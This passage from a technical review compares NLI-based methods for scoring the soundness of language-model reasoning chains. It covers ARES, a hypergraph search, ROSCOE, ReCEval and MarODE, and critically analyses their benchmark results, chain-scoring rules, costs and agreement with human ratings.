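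An unsupported earlier step can also contradict a correct later one. Suppose step 6 corrects step 4: "No, the museum bought The Harbour before 1950." The source supports step 6, but step 4 contradicts it. The method as described in the paper doesn't require the contradicting segment to be supported, so it could flag the correction. ARES would handle this case better because it would include step 4 in the premise in only 1% of the runs.

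Because the source is the first segment, the distance limit on implied links also means that the source can weakly support only the first two steps by itself. A later step that the source merely suggests becomes an orphan unless it has a recent supported step as a second premise. This may be why the search rejected the claim described earlier that an emergency was unlikely, which was the fourth step and which the physicians had approved.

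The mistake then affected a later step, which recommended reassurance and monitoring. The physicians considered this recommendation wrong. The search marked the step as unsupported because it relied on the claim about emergencies. It was right to reject the step, but it did so because it had misjudged the earlier claim, which was sound.

### The hypergraph against direct judges

Kohli and colleagues tested the method on 916 segments from 100 solutions in Hard2Verify, a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, and on 305 segments from 40 cases in UroReason, their own benchmark of clinical reasoning in paediatric urology. Their main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound segments accepted and the share of faulty segments rejected:

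| Model | Maths: direct | Maths: NLI search | Clinical: direct | Clinical: NLI search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.4 | 63.3 | 34.0 | 57.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.4 | 65.2 | 18.7 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 4 | 53.1 | 67.6 | 37.0 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 46.5 | 60.0 | 7.9 | 54.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.4 | – | 43.4 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 67.9 | – | 56.8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1 | – | 56.0 | – |
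| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.2 | – | 26.3 | – |

All four clinical results for the NLI search are only modestly better than chance, since tossing a coin for each segment would give a balanced F1 of about 50. The gains look large because the direct judges start so low. The sample is also small, with 160 sound and 145 faulty segments. The standard error of the best result is about 3 points, and probably more because segments from the same case are not independent, so its lead of 0.9 points over GPT-5.4 mini is very weak evidence of a real difference.

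Balanced F1 is also higher when the two kinds of error are evenly split. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 90.0% of the sound clinical segments and rejected 40.7% of the faulty ones. These rates add up to 131%, compared with 117% for the best version of the NLI search and about 100% for random verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was therefore clearly better than the search at telling sound segments from faulty ones, though it was too lenient. In mathematics, the four models accepted 91% to 97% of the sound segments when judging directly and only 48% to 63% with the search.

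Part of the leniency may come from the direct judges' prompt. The physicians labelled 74 segments as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, the latter because they were vague, incomplete or only partly true. The benchmark counts both groups as faulty, but the prompt listed only inappropriate, unsupported, contradicted or inconsistent segments as grounds for rejection, not vague or partly true ones.

The backward search made more difference in mathematics than in the clinical cases. In mathematics, 23% to 33% of all segments were unsupported, meaning their local support could not be traced back. In the clinical cases, only 6% to 10% were unsupported, while 38% to 46% were orphans. Checking each clinical segment against its immediate premises would therefore have rejected most of the same segments without any search.

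### From step scores to a chain score

ARES produces a score for each step, and the hypergraph a label. Neither method prescribes a chain score, and the choice of combining rule decides whether the extra work makes any difference. These are the scores for the worked chain with step 5 added:

| Rule | All earlier text as premise | ARES |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest step | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.21 |
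| Last step | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.00016 | 0.0000002 |

The worst-step rule does not benefit here, because the original error has already lowered its score to 0.01. The average and the last step's score change a lot. If the conclusion is what matters, the last step's score is the natural choice, since it measures whether the conclusion has support that does not depend on a bad step. An error on a side branch does not lower that score.

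Multiplying ARES scores is a mistake because the score for step 3 already includes the doubt about step 2, so the product counts that doubt twice. It is better to measure how often a sampled run keeps every step. If the source sentences are always kept, the probability of this is exactly the product of the step probabilities, each computed with all earlier text as the premise. Here that product is 0.00016, and computing it requires no sampling.

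*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* tests two of these rules by using them to choose between the original and altered versions of PRMBench solutions. With the average, ARES chose the original 73% of the time and the check against all earlier text chose it 79% of the time. With the last step alone, ARES chose the original 66% of the time, while the check against all earlier text fell to 24% and the plain judge fell to 25%.

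The last-step scores of 24% and 25% are below the 50% expected from choosing at random, most likely because of ties. A checker that gives both last steps 1.00 cannot choose between them, and the test probably counted that as a failure. ARES averages over many runs and so produces fewer ties, which may explain some of the advantage that the paper takes as a sign of ARES's strength. The published error margins also suggest that the test used only about 100 pairs, too few to be sure that the check against all earlier text is better with the average.

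For the hypergraph, the simplest chain score is the share of steps with support. Requiring every step to pass would not work at the acceptance rates found in the clinical cases. If the search accepts 52.5% of sound segments and its errors are independent, only about 1% of flawless seven-step chains would pass. The share of supported steps is less strict but still noisy. A sound eight-step chain would have 52% of its steps supported on average, with a standard deviation of about 18 points, while an entirely faulty one would average 36%.

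### The cost in model calls

Both methods need many more calls than a single check of each step. The table assumes that the hypergraph labels every earlier segment and every pair, and that ARES makes a fresh call for every step of every run, at 95% confidence:

| Steps | All earlier text | ARES, error 0.1 | ARES, error 0.4 | Hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6,700 | 420 | 1,540 |
| 50 | 50 | 19,050 | 1,200 | 22,100 |

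The number of calls to the entailment model grows with the cube of the number of steps for the hypergraph, because each step has many possible pairs of premises. For ARES, it grows only slightly faster than the number of steps. The figures in the table are upper limits, because many runs keep the same set of claims and the program can reuse the earlier verdict. In the experiments, ARES needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number of samples, which would be roughly 200 to 2,100 calls for the 20-step chain. If the entailment model answers only 0 or 1 and the source sentences always stay in, one run is enough because every run is identical.

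Using fewer runs also did little harm. Loosening the acceptable error from 0.1 to 0.4 cut the number of runs for a ten-step chain from 265 to 17. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 fell from 64.0 to 59.5 on PRMBench and from 70.8 to 68.7 on DeltaBench, and changed by less than a point on ten-step ClaimTrees chains and on the recipes. An acceptable error of 0.4 gives almost no guarantee for a score between 0 and 1. Since performance changed so little anyway, most of the entailment verdicts were probably already near 0 or 1, which leaves little for the sampling to average out.

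## How well the chain scores track errors and human ratings

A chain score should fall when the reasoning gets worse. Researchers have tested this by adding errors to sound chains, comparing scores with human ratings, and using scores to choose among several answers to one question.

Planted errors come with exact labels, because the researchers know which chains they damaged and how. Testing on them shows whether a score can detect a given kind of error, but not how often language models make it. Human ratings cover the mistakes that models actually make, but a person rating a chain's overall quality also considers its clarity and whether the answer is right, which NLI doesn't measure.

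Answer selection needs questions with known answers but no raters. It also compares chains for the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions can't distort the result. If hard questions lead to longer chains and more wrong answers, a score that merely falls with length will seem to detect errors across questions, but it will be of little use for choosing among answers to one question. Answer selection has a weakness, though, because a chain can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, warns that such chains can easily fool a weak verifier.

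In the results below, a positive Somers' D means that better chains tend to score higher.

### Errors planted in sound chains

Golovneva and colleagues took the reference chains from six datasets and damaged half of them using 12 rules. Eight of the rules repeat, remove, shuffle, swap or negate steps, add a step from another chain, introduce a grammar error, or change a step's meaning by replacing names. The other four change the numbers or operations in mathematical solutions. These are the results for the ROSCOE score that looks for contradictions between the steps and the source:

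| Planted error | EntailmentBank | EQASC | ProofWriter | MATH | AQUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated step | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Step from another chain | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Repeated step | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Swapped steps | −0.08 | – | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Removed step | 0.05 | −0.24 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| One number replaced | – | – | – | 0.22 | 0.21 |
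| One operation replaced | – | – | – | 0.12 | 0.15 |

The score measures whether steps contradict the source, which explains most of these results. A negated step often contradicts the source, but a repeated step adds no new contradiction. Swapping two steps doesn't change how either compares with the source, so the score's correlation with this error should be zero apart from chance.

Removing a step can even raise the score, because fewer comparisons mean fewer chances of a false alarm. The effect is much larger for ROSCOE's other NLI score, which compares the steps with each other. Its correlation for removed steps was −0.71 on EQASC, where a chain may have only two steps, so removing one can leave no pair to compare.

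Arithmetic errors are hard for NLI because the model has to do the calculation to detect them. If a step says "99 − 5 = 104" instead of "99 + 5 = 104", only the operation is wrong. ASDIV, a set of word problems with one-equation solutions, is an exception, with a correlation of 0.77 for replaced operations. But the score that compares steps with each other also had significant correlations on ASDIV, of 0.20 to 0.23 for three of the four arithmetic errors, even though a single equation has no other step to compare with. The altered equations may therefore differ from the originals in some way unrelated to arithmetic, such as how the program splits them into steps.

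The main table in the ROSCOE paper reports only each score's highest correlation across error types for each dataset. A reader who sees only the EntailmentBank figure could easily assume that the NLI scores detect errors in general, when they mostly detect negation.

### Harder errors in ReCEval

Some ROSCOE errors can also be detected without following the argument. EntailmentBank chains copy many sentences from the source, so a program can find an error planted in one of these sentences by comparing it with the source. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by planting errors only in a chain's derived conclusions.

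In one example, the chain says that moons orbit planets and the Earth is a planet, so the Moon orbits the Earth. The original ROSCOE error changes a copied fact to "earth is not a planet". The harder version keeps the copied facts but concludes that the Moon does not orbit the Earth. One of ROSCOE's similarity scores falls from 0.86 to 0.24 for the original error, but only to 0.67 for the harder one. ReCEval's score falls from 0.91 to 0.21 for the original error and to 0.25 for the harder one.

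For invented content, they used irrelevant sentences that EntailmentBank supplies with each question, which share more words with the source than sentences from other problems do. Their swaps exchange a conclusion with one of its premises. The table shows Somers' D for both sets of errors:

| Planted error | ROSCOE NLI, original | ROSCOE NLI, harder | ReCEval correctness, original | ReCEval correctness, harder |
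|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Negation | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Swap | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

ReCEval's lead is large for invented content and small for negation. However, "ReCEval correctness" is not one score. It stands for three measures, and the paper reports whichever did best on each type of error. The separate results for the harder errors are:

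| Measure | Invented content | Negation | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons entail the conclusion (NLI) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| Stated reasons make the conclusion easier to predict (T5) | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Conclusion does not contradict earlier text (NLI) | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.22 |

The 0.89 for invented content comes from T5, a language model that Prasad and colleagues trained on sound chains from the same dataset, rather than from an NLI model. T5 detects negation poorly, probably because the reasons make a conclusion and its negation almost equally easy to predict. For a user who doesn't know in advance which error a chain contains, the entailment measure is the safest single choice. It still beats ROSCOE's NLI score on invented content, by 0.71 to 0.20. This is good evidence for testing entailment as well as contradiction, since invented content is usually neutral towards the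 source.

The 0.45 for the contradiction measure is less certain, given the score of 0.14 mentioned earlier, which comes from the development data.

Part of the remaining error comes from how the program splits sentences. When Prasad and colleagues kept the same NLI model but replaced their automatic premises and conclusions with those from EntailmentBank's own proofs, the entailment measure rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for invented content and from 0.37 to 0.54 for swaps, again on the development data.

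Detecting repetition requires a different kind of measure, because a repeated sentence entails itself. ReCEval's correctness measures reached only 0.09 on ROSCOE's repeated steps. Its informativeness measure, which uses a language model to test how much each step helps predict the answer, reached 0.66 to 0.68 on the harder repetitions, paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

### Fourteen kinds of edit in MarODE

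Nandi and colleagues tested the same scores on longer and messier text. Five language models each wrote three fact-checking traces for each of 8,600 political claims from the LIAR and PolitiFact datasets, or 25,800 traces per model. A program then applied up to six different edits, chosen at random from 14 kinds, to each trace.

Some of the edits damage the logic by inserting antonyms, distorting words such as "all" and "some", swapping key concepts or adding unsupported conclusions. Others repeat a step, change the order, add an irrelevant remark, remove detail or insert stray hyphens. The label for a trace starts at 1 and falls by 0.1 for each edit, so a trace with six edits gets 0.4.

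The table gives the range of Somers' D across the five models:

| Score | Somers' D |
|---|---|
| MarODE | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| ROSCOE similarity | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| ROSCOE NLI | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| ReCEval | 0.00 to 0.05 |
| Language model judge (Prometheus, 7B) | 0.03 to 0.04 |

The paper's claimed improvement of more than 250% for MarODE is measured against the average of ROSCOE's four groups of scores, two of which are close to zero here. MarODE's correlation is about twice as high as that of ROSCOE's best group.

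### Where MarODE's correlation comes from

MarODE is the average of three components, and most of its success does not come from NLI.

To compute **coherence**, a program uses embeddings to compare the meanings of steps. It starts at a step in the first third of the trace and jumps from step to step at random, with a higher chance of jumping to steps of similar meaning. It does this 256 times. The score is the share of jumps that land on a neighbouring step, so it is high when each step resembles the ones next to it.

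**Quality** is the average of a word-overlap measure of redundancy and directional consistency, the NLI odds score described earlier.

The **Evidence** component compares each step with the most similar evidence sentence. If the two are similar enough, the step scores 0.5 plus a multiple of the entailment probability minus a multiple of the contradiction probability, limited to between 0 and 1. The component's score is the average over all steps.

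Nandi and colleagues tested the components separately and in pairs:

| Components | Somers' D across the five models |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| Evidence | 0.20 to 0.24 |
| Quality | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Coherence and quality | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| Coherence and evidence | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Quality and evidence | 0.20 to 0.24 |

The component with the odds score is a very weak predictor on its own. Adding it to coherence raises the correlation by about 0.04 on average, but the gain could come entirely from its redundancy measure, which is well suited to catching duplicated steps.

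The evidence component does much better, so NLI may be more useful for comparing steps with evidence than for comparing neighbouring steps. But the component also depends on a similarity threshold, and the test does not show how much the NLI probabilities contribute to its 0.20 to 0.24.

On LIAR, coherence and quality together score about 0.28, compared with 0.26 for all three components. Nandi and colleagues conclude that the pair works better, although on PolitiFact it scores 0.26 and all three components score 0.28.

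The coherence score is also biased against long traces. If all steps were equally similar to each other, about 2/n of the jumps in a trace of n steps would land on a neighbouring step, or 0.40 for five steps and 0.33 for six. The paper's formal definition of an edit keeps the number of steps fixed, but its descriptions of duplicated steps and premature verdicts suggest that some edits add steps. If they do, the added length alone can lower coherence.

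### Why the NLI scores fall so far

ROSCOE's NLI score reached 0.86 for negated steps in its own tests but no more than 0.05 here. Nandi and colleagues argue that ROSCOE is tied to the mechanical errors it was designed to detect. That is a fair criticism of its similarity scores, because Golovneva and colleagues fine-tuned their embedding model on damaged chains, which raised one score's correlation for shuffled EntailmentBank steps from −0.02 to 0.94. But the criticism can't explain the NLI result, because they used their NLI model without further training.

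A larger part of the drop comes from the labels. Suppose a score perfectly separated edited traces from unedited ones but did not vary with the number of edits. Its Somers' D would be 1 in ROSCOE's tests, where a chain is either damaged or not. With seven equally common levels, from zero to six edits, the score could order only six of the 21 pairs of levels, the ones that include the unedited level. Its Somers' D would then be 6/21, or 0.29, about the same as MarODE's best result. A worst-step rule is meant to detect whether a chain has a serious error, so a test that counts errors puts it at a disadvantage.

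The labels also treat all edits as equally harmful. A trace with one unsupported conclusion gets 0.9, while a trace with a repeated step, a repeated definition and some stray hyphens gets 0.7. A score that measured validity well would rank the second trace higher and so agree less with the labels. The unedited traces get a perfect label, although they come from models of 3 to 20 billion parameters and the program checked only their format.

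Even so, the labels explain only part of the NLI scores' poor results. A score that caught every inserted antonym and none of the other 13 edits would still reach about 0.19. False alarms are the most likely reason for the rest of the gap. A fact-check of a false claim has to contradict that claim, so many unedited traces probably contain a strong contradiction already. Under the worst-step rule, an edit can then lower the score only a little. If this were true of 85% of the traces, a score that caught every antonym would reach only about 0.03.

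The versions of ROSCOE and ReCEval in this comparison also differ from the originals. Nandi and colleagues used one NLI model, deberta-xlarge-mnli, for every method, so that no method could score better just by having a better NLI model. But the original ReCEval used a model trained on five datasets, including ANLI, and in the experiments on implied entailment described earlier, training on ANLI helped a model recognise inferences that MNLI training misses. They also describe ReCEval as testing entailment between the steps and the final conclusion, whereas the original tests whether the reasons inside each step entail that step's conclusion. If their code follows this description, ReCEval's result is weak evidence of how well the published method works.

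### Human ratings of model-written chains

Golovneva and colleagues asked five experts to rate chains from 1 to 5 for overall quality and coherence, and to mark any of nine types of error in each step. Each chain took about two and a half minutes. Crowd workers paid more than $30 an hour had not been accurate enough.

Prasad and colleagues used these ratings to compare the two methods. The table shows their results for GSM8K, with the number of chains out of 200 in which the experts found each error:

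| Human judgment | ReCEval correctness | ROSCOE NLI | Chains with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.28 | – |
| Coherence | 0.31 | 0.26 | – |
| Conflict with the question | 0.37 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Faulty logic | 0.25 | 0.22 | 57 |
| Lack of common sense | 0.21 | 0.18 | 58 |
| Invented content | 0.28 | 0.22 | 8 |
| Arithmetic error | 0.24 | 0.09 | 7 |
| Repetition | 0.63 | 0.98 | 2 |

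A Somers' D of 0.36 means that, leaving ties aside, the score puts about 68% of differently rated pairs in the right order. That is useful for comparing large groups of chains but not reliable enough for judging a single chain. ReCEval's lead in overall quality doesn't depend much on choosing the best measure, since its three correctness measures scored 0.36, 0.34 and 0.32.

The last rows are much less informative. With two faulty chains among 200, the correlation for an uninformative score would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. With seven faulty chains, it would be about 0.2. ROSCOE's 0.98 for repetition is not statistically significant, and there is no good reason to expect an NLI contradiction score to detect repetition.

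The most common problem the experts found was missing steps, in 81 of the 200 chains, but the table does not include it. Prasad and colleagues left this error out of their tests because it is hard to detect without a reference chain. A chain can omit much of the argument without containing a contradiction, and ROSCOE's NLI score could not detect removed steps in the planted tests.

On DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs, ReCEval and ROSCOE's NLI score scored almost the same on overall quality, at 0.22 and 0.20. ReCEval did better on conflicts with the paragraph, at 0.54 compared with 0.39. But fewer than 20% of these chains have more than one step, so DROP mainly tests how well the methods score a single step rather than how well their rules combine steps.

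### Human ratings in MarODE

Nandi and colleagues collected a second set of ratings. Three experts rated 600 traces, 150 from each of four datasets, on questions about logic, clarity, grounding in the evidence and overall quality. These are the correlations:

| Score | EntailmentBank | ProofWriter | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarODE | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Coherence alone | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
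| Quality alone | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Evidence alone | 0.17 | 0.14 | – | 0.07 |
| ROSCOE NLI | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| ReCEval | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |

With 150 traces, chance alone gives Somers' D a standard deviation of about 0.06. All four of ROSCOE's results are therefore compatible with no relationship, as are three of ReCEval's. ReCEval scores slightly higher than MarODE on StrategyQA, but the gap is too small to mean much.

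The quality component does far better on ProofWriter and StrategyQA than on the edited fact-checks. This is the best evidence so far that the odds score might track human judgment, but raters may simply have disliked repetition, which the component also penalises.

On GSM8K, ReCEval's correlation with human ratings is 0.36 in the ROSCOE set but 0.05 in the set from Nandi and colleagues. The ROSCOE chains came from a language model and contained many errors, while Nandi and colleagues describe their traces as "high-quality reference data" from established benchmarks. A score that detects errors is less able to distinguish between chains when few of them contain errors.

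To see how much this matters, suppose a score detects every faulty chain but does not measure style. Of 150 chains, 60 are faulty and get the lowest rating, and the other 90 are sound and split evenly between ratings of 4 and 5. The score correctly orders the 5,400 pairs with one faulty and one sound chain, but does no better than chance on the 2,025 pairs of sound chains with different ratings. Its Somers' D is 5,400/7,425, or 0.73. If only three of the 150 chains are faulty, its Somers' D falls to 0.08.

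The low correlations on EntailmentBank probably have the same cause. Its reference proofs are mostly valid, so although an NLI score easily detects a planted negation, the originals contain almost no errors for it to detect. The raters still gave them different marks, perhaps for clarity or flow, and the coherence and redundancy measures are better suited to detecting such differences. The different NLI model and the possible change to ReCEval may also have lowered ReCEval's results, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects from that of the choice of chains.

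### Choosing among sampled answers

Prasad and colleagues had FLAN-T5-XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, write 20 chains for each GSM8K test problem. They then kept the answer from the chain with the best score:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One chain, always choosing the likeliest next word | 17.3% |
| ROSCOE similarity scores | 17.8% |
| ROSCOE NLI | 19.0% |
| ReCEval informativeness | 18.7% |
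| ReCEval correctness | 19.6% |
| ReCEval, both | 20.5% |

The test set has 1,319 problems, so choosing answers by ReCEval's correctness score solved about eight more than choosing them by ROSCOE's NLI score. The gain over a single chain is clearer, at about 42 problems for the combined score. But the table doesn't include a majority vote over the same 20 answers, which needs no scoring model, or show how often at least one of the 20 was right, which is the most any score could achieve. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model failed about four-fifths of a set of grade-school problems, and a score that helps avoid its mistakes may not detect the rarer and subtler mistakes of current models.

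Wang and colleagues, whose Alignment Score compares a chain with a reference chain, selected chains in two ways. The first takes the chain with the highest score, so the score can change the answer. The second takes a majority vote, then picks the highest-scoring chain that supports the winning answer. Because the vote decides the answer, the second method can improve the explanation but not the answer's accuracy.

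The selection test in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* checks whether the score can detect planted errors, because the wrong choice is always a deliberately altered solution. The results are easier to interpret than answer accuracy, but they don't show whether the score would help with a model's own mistakes.

Recent methods for choosing answers often use other signals. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) applies process reward models to three sets of mathematics problems, with majority voting as a baseline. In its preliminary tests, choosing answers by their lowest step score worked better than choosing by their average step score, so it uses the lowest score for those models.

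*PiCSAR* (2025) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own text. For a question x, a chain r and an answer y, the score is

log p(r given x) + log p(y given r and x).

The first term measures how likely the model was to write the chain, and the second measures its confidence in the answer given the chain. In this form, the first term has the same length bias as the product rule. Ten extra words, each with a probability of 0.9, lower the score by about 1.05. A familiar mistake can also score well, because the model is likely to write it. An NLI model could in principle catch some of those mistakes, because it judges whether the steps fit together rather than how likely the model was to write them.
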